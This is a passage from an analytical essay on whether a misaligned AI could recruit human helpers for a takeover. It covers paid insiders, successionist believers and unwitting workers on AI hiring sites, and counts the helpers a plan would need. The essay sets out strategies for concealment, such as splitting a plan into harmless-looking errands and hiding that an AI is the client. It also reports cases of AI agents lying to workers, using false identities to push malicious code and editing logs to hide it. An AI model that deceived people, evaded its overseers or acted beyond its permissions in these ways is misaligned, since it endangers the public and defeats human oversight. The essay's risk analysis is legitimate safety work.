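Money was the most common main motive in every period, but among those who began spying after 1990 it was barely ahead of loyalty to another country or cause. Only 10% of that group spied for money alone. The others who wanted money also had a grievance, a divided loyalty or some other reason. Herbig's team inferred these motives from public records and warns that ranking them is subjective. Still, the figures suggest that an offer of cash works best on an insider who already has another reason to accept.

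Only four of these 209 people made a million dollars or more, and all four began before 1990. Of the 94 known to have received nothing, about half were caught before they could pass anything on, and about a quarter acted from ideology or loyalty and did not ask for payment. Surveillance and tips accounted for about three-fifths of the known methods of detection.

Of the 67 people in the latest group, 25 spied mainly for money. If four million Americans held security clearances at any one time, a round number assumed for illustration, those 25 would be about one in 160,000 over 26 years. At that rate, there is a 0.3% chance that even one of the 500 staff at the facility in the previous section would spy mainly for money.

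That figure almost certainly underestimates the willing share. It leaves out spies who were never caught, and most cleared Americans never received an offer from a foreign government. Of the latest group, 59% volunteered. The figure does show that insiders rarely sell secrets on their own initiative, so an AI that wanted an insider's help would probably have to make offers.

### From a human paymaster to an AI

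*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models a contest over job automation between people who want to restrict AI that replaces workers and people who want to deploy it freely. It lists "collaborationism" among the reasons the first side may fail to unite. The term can cause confusion here because a collaborationist in this sense could be a worker who profits lawfully from automation. Such people may be very numerous, but they are not accomplices of a misaligned AI, and their number doesn't indicate how many people would commit a crime for one.

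The human cases are better evidence, but they come mostly from police files, which leave out most people who refused and so make recruits look easier to find than they are. The files also leave out people who took the money and were never caught. Those people may have been more careful, in which case the files make paid helpers look clumsier than they are. The two biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

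Each of the sabotage and espionage schemes also had a government behind it, which could offer more than money. ICCT describes criminals who vanished from Russian wanted lists and reappeared in Europe as saboteurs. It also found Ukrainian refugees whose contact was someone they had known before the war. In Herbig's latest group of Americans, a friend or relative recruited 41% of those who had not volunteered. An AI can't cancel a prison sentence, and it has no old friends or relatives to recruit. It might persuade a first helper to bring in others, but it would still have to approach that first person as a stranger.

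Governments can also survive having many of their recruits caught. Iran has lost dozens of Israeli recruits and has kept looking for more, because the arrests don't threaten the Iranian state's existence. For an AI in hiding, one arrest could lead investigators to the servers it runs on, so a campaign in which many recruits are caught may be ruinous, at least until the AI is safe from shutdown. This risk seems a stronger reason for doubt than any shortage of funds. Karnofsky's AIs could plausibly earn a million dollars, which would pay for a thousand jobs at $1,000 each.

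Iran launched missiles at Israel in 2024 and fought a 12-day war with it in 2025. Some Israelis still took Iran's money while knowing or suspecting where it came from, even though their own families lived within range. This gives proponents a good reply to critics who say that nobody would take money to harm their own side. These Israelis may have reasoned that one more photograph for Iran would make no difference to the war, and a person who leases a building for an AI could reason the same way.

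But someone who photographs a naval base for $400 expects to be alive next month to spend it, whereas money from an AI that intends to kill everyone is worthless to anyone who understands and believes the plan. A knowing helper who wanted only money would have to think that the AI would fail, that it would spare them, or that it wanted something less than extinction. The last is possible, since an AI could take power and leave people alive. The cases don't show whether people would knowingly help such an AI for money, because none of the saboteurs, mules or spies was asked to help against humanity as a whole.

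An AI could find helpers more easily by hiding its purpose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of the people it approached would do a small illegal job for an anonymous client, and that only 1% of those would still do it if they knew the client was an AI trying to take power. The AI would need to approach about 5,000 people for each helper if it told them the truth, but only about 50 if it didn't. Each of the extra 4,950 people could report it, which gives it a strong reason to hide its purpose. For lawful errands, it may not even need to hide that it is an AI, since there is already a marketplace where AI agents hire people.

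## People who would help out of conviction

Someone could knowingly help a misaligned AI because they believe that AI should replace humanity, that humanity should end, that AI would govern better than people do, or that a particular AI deserves their loyalty. Unlike someone who helps only for money, such a person may want the AI to succeed even if it intends to kill everyone, or may care more about the AI than about everyone else.

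### Successionism

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. One of its best-known defenders is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that succession to AI, or to people augmented by AI, is inevitable for four reasons: no organisation speaks for all of humanity or can settle how to run the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at human-level intelligence, and the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

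That prediction alone gives nobody a reason to help, but Sutton also thinks people should welcome succession. In his view, the universe has passed from dust to stars, then to planets with life, and is now entering an age of designed beings. He thinks people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and take pride in them. He adds that humanity's poor record so far is a reason to be open to change.

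Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes Sutton as saying that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession." *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026) quotes him as saying that extinction "would be OK" if people really were holding the universe back. But Sutton told Patel that succession could turn out badly, and that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people." The abstract of his talk *The future of AI* also calls for decentralised cooperation instead of centralised control based on fear.

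Anyone who held exactly these views would object to an AI takeover, since a takeover happens against humanity's will. They might still decline to fight one. That is much less than actively helping the AI, but it would matter if they were the person who should have raised the alarm.

Other successionists have standards for the successor. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella organised a symposium in San Francisco called "Worthy Successor". According to a magazine report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Faggella thinks advanced AI should aim at an intelligence so wise that "you would gladly prefer that it (not humanity)" determine the future of life. An AI that only wanted to make paperclips would fail that test. Patel similarly told Sutton that a Russian who wanted change before the revolution would have been wise to ask what kind. A successionist with any standards would want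 to know what the AI planned to do with the world, and a misaligned AI might have to lie about it.

Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of accelerating AI, seems less demanding. Hendrycks quotes him as saying that anyone who wants more intelligence in the universe should not stay "perpetually anchored to the human form". If intelligence is all that matters, a misaligned AI might qualify for support simply by being intelligent enough.

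### Wanting humanity to end, or to be ruled

Some people would like humanity to end whether or not anything replaces it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, founded in 1991, and describes a hypothetical future in which such wishes become common. In that scenario, some people want justice for genocide or environmental damage, some believe that ending human life would stop an endless cycle of unhappiness, and some want the power of killing everyone. The paper doesn't estimate how many people feel this way now.

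These people might be the easiest for an AI to recruit honestly for a lethal plan, because it would not need to promise them anything about the world afterwards. But the movement's name includes the word "voluntary", and someone who hopes people will choose to die out may be horrified by a plan to kill them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, discussed in a later section, shows that a group can overcome that objection.

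More people might accept AI rule because they think it would be better for humans. Hendrycks cites the philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who argues for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because he thinks they are more likely than humans to answer important moral questions correctly. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, has written that "human takeover might be worse than AI takeover." As Hendrycks acknowledges, Davidson was comparing AI control with one person ruling the world, not with democracy.

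Neither position is an offer to help an AI seize power without permission, and both depend on the AI having good values, which a misaligned AI may only pretend to have. Still, this is probably the easiest of the four beliefs for such an AI to exploit, because the helper doesn't have to wish anyone harm, and corrupt or incompetent governments give them reasons to prefer rule by an AI.

### Loyalty to one AI system

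A person loyal to a particular AI may see it as a friend or partner and want to protect it, as the GPT-4o users did when OpenAI withdrew the model. Others might want to protect an AI on principle. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes Sutton's argument that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. Someone who agreed could see helping an AI escape as a rescue, even if they didn't want it to rule anybody.

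A criminal case in England shows that a chatbot with no plan of its own can still influence someone attached to it. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He had a loaded crossbow and said he was there to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with "Sarai", a companion he had created on the app Replika, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) recounts that when he told Sarai his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it replied, "That's very wise."

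But Chail had the idea before he started using the chatbot. Hilliard (2023), in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, found that he had thought of killing the Queen earlier that year, before he became psychotic. He bought the crossbow in November and joined Replika on 2 December. He later told a psychiatrist that a major motive was the prospect of being united with Sarai after death. Yet Sarai had also told him that his purpose was to live, and he said remembering this made him give himself up. Hilliard sentenced him to nine years in custody.

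An AI with a plan would presumably have been more consistent. Even so, the case of one severely ill man is weak evidence of how many people would commit a crime for a chatbot, and his poor judgement would have made him an unreliable accomplice.

### Hendrycks's charge against utilitarians

Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, is more worried about people who work at AI companies. *Suicidal Compassion*, published on 9 September 2026, is about utilitarians, who believe that the right action is whichever produces the most wellbeing, no matter whose it is. If AIs can be happy and could eventually vastly outnumber humans, a universe full of flourishing AIs might contain far more wellbeing than one that humans kept for themselves. A utilitarian might then accept some risk of human extinction to create such a universe.

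Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people the essay names would endorse extinction, and that they might prefer a future that reserves a small part of the universe for humans. But he argues that they may not get to choose such a compromise. If the public voted to limit AI's power and keep humans in control of society, utilitarians who thought this would sacrifice an enormous amount of future wellbeing might be tempted to release AIs that could take control. Hendrycks therefore calls utilitarian influence at these companies an "insider threat".

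The evidence that real employees would do this is thin. Much of it consists of jobs, friendships and marriages that connect AI companies to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has many utilitarian members. These connections may show that staff have encountered utilitarian ideas, but not that staff would break the law for them. One of the people Hendrycks names is Karnofsky, now at Anthropic, who had publicly warned that AI systems could defeat humanity.

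Effective altruists disagreed about the essay. *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a post on a forum for the movement, called it "excellent" and said effective altruists needed to be ready to answer it. Others replied that their movement works hard to prevent extinction, and that a utilitarian can favour human control because AIs might be incapable of wellbeing or might suffer.

They also pointed out that a misaligned AI would pursue its own arbitrary goals and not anyone's wellbeing. A utilitarian who understood this would have as much reason as anyone else to refuse to help it. Hendrycks's scenario differs because the people who release the AI believe it shares their values. If it does, it is not misaligned from their point of view, though the public would reject what it does. If they have misjudged it, they have helped a misaligned AI by mistake. The danger from utilitarians therefore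 depends partly on how well they can tell whether an AI shares their values.

### How many people hold these views

Recent surveys measure people's fears and expectations about AI much better than they measure how many would accept being replaced or ruled by it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of AI, found that half of American adults think advanced AI is very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if developers neglect safeguards, and that 64% wanted an immediate pause in developing it until it is proven safe. Respondents rated "replacement" and "extinction" among the top reasons not to develop it. Not all of the other 36% want AI to replace humanity, since people who doubt that AI is dangerous may also oppose a pause.

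*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not put AI in their top two. This does not show that they accept extinction, because a voter can oppose it and still put rent and healthcare first.

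The closest available poll question about AI authority is about the workplace. In a Quinnipiac University (2026) poll of 1,397 American adults, 15% said they would be willing to work for an AI boss, as TechSpot reports. That is very different from accepting an AI as ruler, because an employee can resign and the law still applies. The same poll found that most people would want a human involved in reading medical scans even if AI had proved more accurate. Many people would therefore want to keep human judgement even where a machine's was better.

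Surveys of AI researchers leave a similar gap. In 2024, for *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts asked people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals what they expected from advanced AI. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports that more than half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and that 72% wanted more priority for safety research. The first figure doesn't show how many would approve of such an outcome, and the second suggests that most would like to prevent it.

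Only Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, puts a number on successionism within the industry. According to Hendrycks, Critch estimates that about 5% of AI professionals think humans should accept extinction because AI will be fitter to survive. Critch thinks another 10% or so are comfortable with extinction because they believe AI will be morally superior. These are his estimates rather than survey results. A proper survey would help, though careless and joking answers would distort it.

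### From belief to action

Even if Critch is right, most of those people would probably never help a misaligned AI. Few people with extreme views act on them. A successionist who works at an AI company can also pursue the aim of AI succeeding humanity by doing their job, legally and for a good salary. Leaking a model or disabling a safeguard would risk their career and freedom, and might provoke the crackdown they most want to avoid.

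That reason would weaken if governments halted AI development. Successionists who had been content to wait might then see an escaped AI as their last chance. So the halt, while making the public safer, could also increase the share of AI company staff willing to help such an AI, and many of them would become willing at the same time.

Low public support is not reassuring, mainly because even a few supporters could help a misaligned AI if they had the right access. In Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Microsoft researcher Jaron Lanier says that few people believe humans should make way for AI, but that those who do are "positioned in stations of great influence". The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

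*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that some people adopt successionism to relieve a tension between their wish to be good and their work on a technology they believe could be catastrophic. The tension grows as they get closer to the work, and successionism relieves it by letting them see themselves as heroes of a better future. More common beliefs also relieve it, such as the belief that it is better for responsible people to build AI first. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show how many people have become successionists this way.

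A calculation with mostly invented numbers shows how much the share of successionists could matter. Suppose an AI company has 3,000 employees, and one successionist in 1,000 would break the law to help an AI that asked. If 0.1% of the staff were successionists, there would be three of them, and the chance that at least one would help would be 0.3%. If 15% were (the sum of Critch's two estimates), there would be 450, and the chance would be about 36%. But if only one successionist in 100,000 would help, the chance would be less than 0.5% even with 450 of them. The chance depends as much on this rate, which nobody has measured, as on the number of successionists.

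It would be hard to measure how common such views are among employees, who have good reason to hide them. Hendrycks describes Michael Druggan, an employee of the AI company xAI who expressed successionist opinions online and soon afterwards announced that the job had ended because of posts about "AI philosophy". Dismissing people who say such things removes their access, but it also encourages others to keep quiet. A company could then employ several potential helpers without knowing who they were.

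## People who would help without knowing it

Unwitting help is the strongest part of the argument, because people can't refuse to help a misaligned AI if they don't recognise that they are helping one. Its advantage over knowing help is greatest when the pool of people is small. In the facility with 500 staff, a willing share of one in 10,000 gave a 4.9% chance of at least one knowing helper. If 1% of the staff would carry out a plausible request without checking where it came from (also an invented figure), the chance of at least one unwitting helper is over 99%. Screening staff for loyalty would not reduce that chance, because the person who carries out the request may be loyal.

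The AI has to make the task look ordinary to the person doing it, which is much easier for some tasks than for others.

### Three kinds of ignorance

A helper may not know that the requester is an AI, or may know that but not what the task is for. A helper who knows both may still misjudge the harm, perhaps because they believe the AI has permission for what it is doing.

Telling people that a requester is an AI would remove only the first kind of ignorance, which may be the least important. Hundreds of thousands of people have signed up on a website to work for AI agents, so learning that a client was an AI would be unlikely to make them refuse.

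Ignorance of the purpose is harder to correct, because the AI may be the only party that knows the whole plan. It is also normal, since most jobs would be impossible if workers insisted on tracing the final use of everything they did. A courier who delivers a sealed box without asking what it is for isn't being careless.

Someone may be well informed about an AI's request and still misjudge the harm. For example, a technician might know that an AI wants access to more computers, hear its reasons and agree because it has always been reliable. The technician isn't a knowing helper, because they don't realise the AI is acting without authority. More detail about the request might not change their mind, since their mistake is about the AI.

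### A marketplace where AI agents hire people

RentAHuman launched in February 2026 as a site where AI agents could find people, give them tasks and pay them. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) analysed the 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February. Of these, 99 (32.7%) had come through programmatic channels, which let software post a job without using the website. The median offer was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the listings offered less than $10.

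A programmatic listing may come from a person's script rather than an autonomous AI, since both can use the same channels. Some accounts did look automated. One posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds, and another asked workers to phone an organisation and submit the answers directly to a program. But a person could have set up either account and chosen its tasks. Automated posting can also be undercounted, because software that operates a web browser looks like a human user. Mehta and Deshkumar therefore treat 32.7% as a minimum. They found direct evidence of people abusing the site, but only suggestive evidence of agents going beyond what their users wanted, such as an account named after a coding assistant that advertised parts of a software project.

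Workers had no reliable way to tell which clients were AIs. The site labelled the poster as "human" on 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that came through programmatic channels.

The labels had become more varied by the end of May, when YeckehZaare collected 779 listings for *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026). Of these, 676 were labelled human, 72 agent or bot, and 31 "other". Users or the platform choose these labels, and no one can check them from the public data. The site's founder similarly told Pérez Colomé, in an interview for *Hire a human* (2026), that people who run or use agents post most of the listings.

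Clients can learn much more about workers than workers learn about clients. YeckehZaare found that 31% of listings required some proof of the worker's identity. A worker might therefore have to identify themselves to a client without knowing whether that client was a person.

Mehta and Deshkumar sorted the abusive listings into six classes: fraudulent accounts, impersonation, reconnaissance, social media manipulation, help getting past login checks, and referral bonus fraud. The counts for these classes add up to 35, but the paper gives a figure of 51 abusive listings for its test of simple listing screens. Roughly 12% or 17% of the listings were abusive, depending on which number is right.

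Even researchers can't always tell what a listing is for. One listing asked for someone to meet a man at the door of a Barcelona club at an exact time and hand him a cold soft drink. Mehta and Deshkumar classed it as relevant to security, while Krook quotes it to illustrate a site full of experimenters, grifters and people who want to post something "meme-worthy". A worker deciding whether to buy the drink had no more information than the researchers did.

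### How much work the site provides

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* gives a misleading figure for how many of the jobs found workers. It states that 295 of the 303 listings (97.4%) were filled or partially filled, but its own table shows 168 listings still open. A listing can offer hundreds of places, and the 295 must be a count of places filled, because the paper attributes 194 of them to just nine listings. The 303 listings offered 12,049 places in total, so the correct share is about 2.4%.

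Other figures in the paper conflict too. The text gives 50,953 applications, but a table that breaks them down by channel adds up to 29,953 and shows that 0.8% of applications led to a filled place. Whichever total is right, there were more than 100 applications for every place filled, so far more people were willing to work for an unknown client than there were jobs for them.

These counts may miss some work. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 recorded no places filled. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it and sent proof, but the client never accepted the application or paid. If that is common, clients are getting work from people the site doesn't record as hired.

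Reporters also found little paid work there. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes how Reece Rogers of WIRED offered his time for $5 an hour and no agent contacted him. He then took a job putting up flyers at 50 cents each, but when he went to collect them, he was told they weren't ready. He earned nothing in two days, and every task he found was advertising for AI startups. Futurism's *Liberation Day* describes a content creator who released a lobster into the sea and filmed it for a bot's account, then complained that he hadn't been paid for two days of work. The people behind the bot said that they had sent the money, but that the site "barely works for human users".

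The number of profiles is nevertheless large. The site reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of its launch, and JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) gives 776,000 sign-ups by July, again by the platform's own count. RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertised more than 787,000 profiles in early December. If these counts are comparable, growth had nearly stopped by the summer. A profile is also easy to create and doesn't mean its owner is still looking for work.

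Demand seems weak across this kind of marketplace. When YeckehZaare collected the listings in May, 404 of the 779 had been cancelled, and two rival sites had one listing between them. *Hire a human* calls RentAHuman's success symbolic for now.

But a misaligned AI wouldn't need a special marketplace. Krook points out that an agent with a login and a means of payment could hire people through general freelance sites such as Fiverr and Upwork. It could also hire them through a company. Fortune (2026) reports that when an Andon Labs café run by AI agents needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened CVs, interviewed people by phone and made offers. At the company's shop in San Francisco, an agent hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay.

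Such a job is ordinary except for who the manager is. If the agent running a business like this were misaligned and nobody had noticed, the staff could serve its plan just by doing their jobs, even if they knew their manager was an AI.

Hiring many people this way would still take considerable organisation. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) found no general protocol, among the systems it examined, for recruiting and paying people across institutions and verifying their work. For now, an AI would have to combine job sites, payment services and its own checks.

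### Workers who each see one errand

An AI could hide its purpose by giving each worker only a small part of the job. JURIST describes an agent that splits an intrusive investigation of a private person into small, harmless-looking errands and gives them to different strangers. Only the agent and whoever instructed it would see the combined result.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind*, the paper in which Krook discusses the Chail case, applies this idea to crime. In one of its five scenarios, a user tells an agent to make lots of money, and the agent starts an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people to set up a company, arrange its finances and organise meetings. The user never wanted a crime, and the workers may not know they are part of one. In another scenario, agents hire other agents, which hire people, so workers in one branch know nothing about the others. The remaining scenarios involve a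 user who intends a crime, a user nobody can identify, and a group of users with no clear leader.

In all five, the workers' criminal liability depends on what they knew. The law has long recognised the "innocent agent", a person who unknowingly carries out someone else's crime. Krook cites the English case of Saunders and Archer, in which a husband gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and passed the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder but not the wife. She had no reason to refuse her child the apple, so a stronger conscience would not have stopped her.

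The threat of punishment can't deter people who have no idea they are doing wrong, though it may influence those who have some idea. Krook notes that a worker who suspects a crime and deliberately avoids asking may be guilty through wilful ignorance, which gives workers with suspicions a reason to ask. If the user is untraceable, the worker may be the only person the police can identify, and Krook expects the authorities to look hard for a way to hold the worker responsible.

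These scenarios are hypothetical, but there is better evidence that the method works for human employers. Some of Russia's recruits committed sabotage without knowing who the client was, though they usually knew they were committing arson. To use only people who didn't know they were doing anything wrong, an AI would have to divide its plan into tasks that each looked harmless.

An AI can most easily keep its helpers from knowing what they are helping with when they supply pieces of information, because it can put those together itself. Physical parts are harder because somebody has to bring them to one place and assemble them, and that person sees more of the plan than anyone who supplied a part. They may still misunderstand it, particularly if the finished object has an ordinary use. For example, builders could see every room of a data centre and learn nothing about what an AI would later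 do with it.

### Two attempts to deceive a stranger

The best-known case of an AI deceiving a worker dates from 2023. Before OpenAI released its model GPT-4, outside researchers tested whether it could acquire resources and avoid being shut down. During the test, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to complete a check designed to keep bots off a website. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped.

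This was a single conversation about a quick job that looked harmless, so it is no evidence of how many workers would have believed GPT-4. The researchers also gave the model a good deal of help, including operating the website for it, so the episode is only weak evidence of what GPT-4 could have done alone. It does show that a person can ask the right question and still help the model because they accept a false answer.

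The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models, described a more serious case in its *Incident Report* of August 2026. AISI had given agents a difficult cyber security challenge, deliberately allowing them internet access and switching off some of their safety filters. According to the report, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used false identities to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve the code.

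The maintainer refused. AISI learned of the activity separately on 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all test runs within an hour of the alert, three days after the behaviour began. They later found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

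The agents were trying to complete the challenge, not to take over anything, and nobody had told them to deceive people. In some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules, though similar behaviour occurred in runs without that problem. AISI doesn't yet know to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional test. The case is still better evidence than the TaskRabbit episode, because the agent chose its own human target and no researcher helped it.

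It is also an example of human refusal working against an AI that was hiding its identity. The maintainer didn't need to know that an AI was behind the request, because the code was reason enough to refuse it. In other cases, maintainers have accepted code from an AI that concealed what it was. Apostol reports in *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* that an agent calling itself "Kai Gritun" proposed more than 100 changes to software projects in two weeks, and that major projects accepted some of them. These were ordinary contributions, so the maintainers' ignorance did no obvious damage, but a record of useful work might make maintainers less careful with a later request.

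A maintainer who turns down an AI may have to do so repeatedly and under pressure. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the agent in the AISI test, when challenged, edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. Krook describes another agent that published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

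### Ordinary tasks and unusual ones

Critics can reply that people will unwittingly help mainly with ordinary tasks, because an unusual one makes them ask what it is for. The maintainer's refusal fits this reply, and so does that of the woman in the Israeli case who recognised a naval base and would not film it. Rogers hesitated when an agent offered $110 for delivering flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic's offices, and the ten messages it sent him in 24 hours put him off further.

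People will do strange things for strangers if the task seems harmless. Pérez Colomé found a RentAHuman listing that offered €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of Porto's city hall for ten minutes and recording a video. Somebody did it, though the listing gave no reason. People may be less suspicious on a site known for stunts, because odd requests are normal there. In Budapest, an artist used the site to pay someone $70 to stand in a square for two hours with a sign announcing that an AI had hired them.

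Some people also apply for jobs that ought to worry them. The median listing in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample drew 29 applications. A request for help in getting past a login check drew 79, and a post linked to a scheme for impersonating job candidates drew 72. Applying is easy, and some of these people might have withdrawn once they understood the work. Others may have understood it and wanted the money, in which case they would be unwitting only about who the client was.

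With that many applicants, a client can lose most of them and still hire someone. If nine in ten of a listing's 29 applicants withdrew, about three would remain. The reply is therefore weak for any task that the general public can do, however strange.

An AI would have more trouble finding unwitting help for tasks that need someone from a small qualified pool. Software maintainers, laboratory staff and control room operators know what a normal request looks like, and part of their job is to question unusual ones. In a facility with 500 staff, of whom 1% would comply without checking, an AI that couldn't tell which ones would have to try about 100 people on average before it succeeded. Nearly all of those people would have had a chance to notice that something was wrong.

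The reply is also weaker against a plan made up mostly of ordinary work, such as renting servers, leasing a warehouse or constructing a building. Most of what Karnofsky's AIs would need done is routine in this way. An AI might need thousands of unwitting helpers for such a plan and find them as easily as any other employer could. But if a plan requires a specialist to do something plainly dangerous, the AI must either deceive the specialist about their own field or get them to help knowingly.

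## How many competent helpers a plan needs

The number of people a plan requires matters less than how hard it would be to fill the hardest job. If a misaligned AI needs 200 builders and one official who can waive an inspection, it will probably have no trouble finding the builders, so the plan's success depends on recruiting the official.

### Counting by the scarcest function

Counting the helpers a plan needs starts with listing every task the plan requires and removing those the AI or a machine can do. For each remaining task, the reader needs to know how many people it takes and how many are able to do it.

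Suppose an AI wants its own data centre on a site where the power supply would fail an inspection. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Function | People needed | People able to do it | How the AI could fill it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, purchasing and accounts | 0 | – | Do the work itself |
| Own the company and sign the lease | 1 | 1,000,000 | Hire almost any local adult |
| Construct the building | 200 | 50,000 | Hire a contractor |
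| Install and repair the servers | 10 | 5,000 | Hire technicians |
| Approve the power supply without an inspection | 1 | 30 | Find an official who will break the rules |

The plan takes 212 people, but 211 of them would be doing ordinary jobs and might never learn who was behind the company. The other, an official, has to do something plainly improper. If one official in 10,000 would agree, the chance that any of the 30 would is 0.3%, and the plan can't have a better chance than that. Critics who object that nobody could recruit 212 accomplices are therefore counting people who don't need to be accomplices, while proponents who point out how easily the AI could find someone to sign a lease are overlooking the official.

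An AI would try to change the plan so that it doesn't need a role few people can fill. For example, it might choose a site that passes inspection, so that it no longer needs a corrupt official. If it couldn't, it could consider other districts to increase the number of officials who could approve a site.

Functions also differ in how long they last. A signature takes a minute, but servers need repairs for as long as the AI runs on them. If technicians stay for two years on average, filling ten posts for a decade takes 50 people, and each newcomer may ask what the servers are for.

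The number of helpers also depends on what the AI wants to achieve. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, led a team that examined how an AI could cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he writes that the AI would have to make extinction its objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and be able to carry on without people to support it. The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these four would fail. An AI that only wanted power could do without the ability to carry on alone, because it could leave people alive and at work.

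### Why a handful might be enough

In the scenario Karnofsky describes in his post on Cold Takes, the AIs would supply most of the skill, since each copy might be as able as a highly paid scientist, software engineer or financial trader. People would have to supply only physical labor, signatures and property, and Karnofsky thinks a fairly modest amount of property could house a huge population of AIs. If he is right, the human helpers would not need rare skills. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar assumption when they suggest that two laboratory assistants might be enough.

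Karnofsky's scenario needs more people as it goes on. His AIs eventually set up factories and build robots and military equipment, and he expects them to work with people who are either allied or unaware. A few allies could start this plan, but they could finish it only if hired workers or robots did most of the later work.

Karnofsky also suggests that the AIs might make a deal with a government to defend a piece of territory. This makes helpers harder to count, because one national leader may command thousands of soldiers and officials who would never have joined the AIs on their own. The AIs would have to persuade only the leader, but the leader would still need those people to obey.

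### Why it might take millions

People run the power plants that supply today's AI systems. A post on the AI Impacts blog argues that an AI that killed everyone under these conditions would be committing suicide. An AI that left people alive but lost their cooperation could also lose its electricity.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debate when AI will become self-sufficient. A self-sufficient AI could maintain and expand its own power plants, factories and chip supply if every human died. Cotra guesses that sustaining the world's AI systems currently takes tens of millions of people. Nobody knows the real figure, and she would like researchers to map every stage of AI production and track how the number changes.

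Lee doubts that thousands of people could be enough while robots still fall short of human abilities. Somebody has to climb telephone poles, crawl through tight spaces to connect cables, and be at a particular mine in Chile when a machine there can't finish a job. These jobs are too scattered for an AI to gather loyal workers in one place and have them do everything.

Lee also questions whether an AI would know enough to replace skilled workers, who rely on tacit knowledge that they acquire by doing a job and may never write down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. The rest of humanity might take decades to restart production, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know something specific, such as which settings keep a certain machine from malfunctioning. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on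 this knowledge, since automating those jobs is profitable, and that a very intelligent AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

An AI that managed people well could get by with fewer of them. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect a period in which AI directs human workers, perhaps by watching through cameras and advising each person. They roughly estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold. Workers would become twice as productive, better organisation would triple output, and the number of manual workers would double as AI took over office jobs. The first two gains would let one person do the work of six. If 30 million people now sustain AI (a figure picked from within Cotra's range), five million could then do the same work, which is still far more accomplices than any AI could plausibly recruit.

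But an AI would not have to recruit these workers, because they already do this work for wages. They may help a takeover attempt without knowing it until the attempt becomes public. They could then stop, and a few thousand followers of the AI could not do the jobs of millions. Electricity workers could hurt the AI soonest, because it might run for years on its existing chips but would shut down quickly without power. But they would find it hard to refuse to work, because a power station that supplies a data centre may also supply a hospital.

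The two positions are therefore compatible. A few helpers might get a takeover started, but millions of people could still stop it later, provided they find out in time and the AI can't force them to work.

### Aum Shinrikyo, lone insiders and very large projects

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had many more helpers than the few Karnofsky imagines. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the cult should launch attacks to hasten the apocalypse. In *Aum Shinrikyo*, a 2012 study for the Center for a New American Security, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues examined the cult's weapons programmes with the help of key insiders. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, summarises it in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

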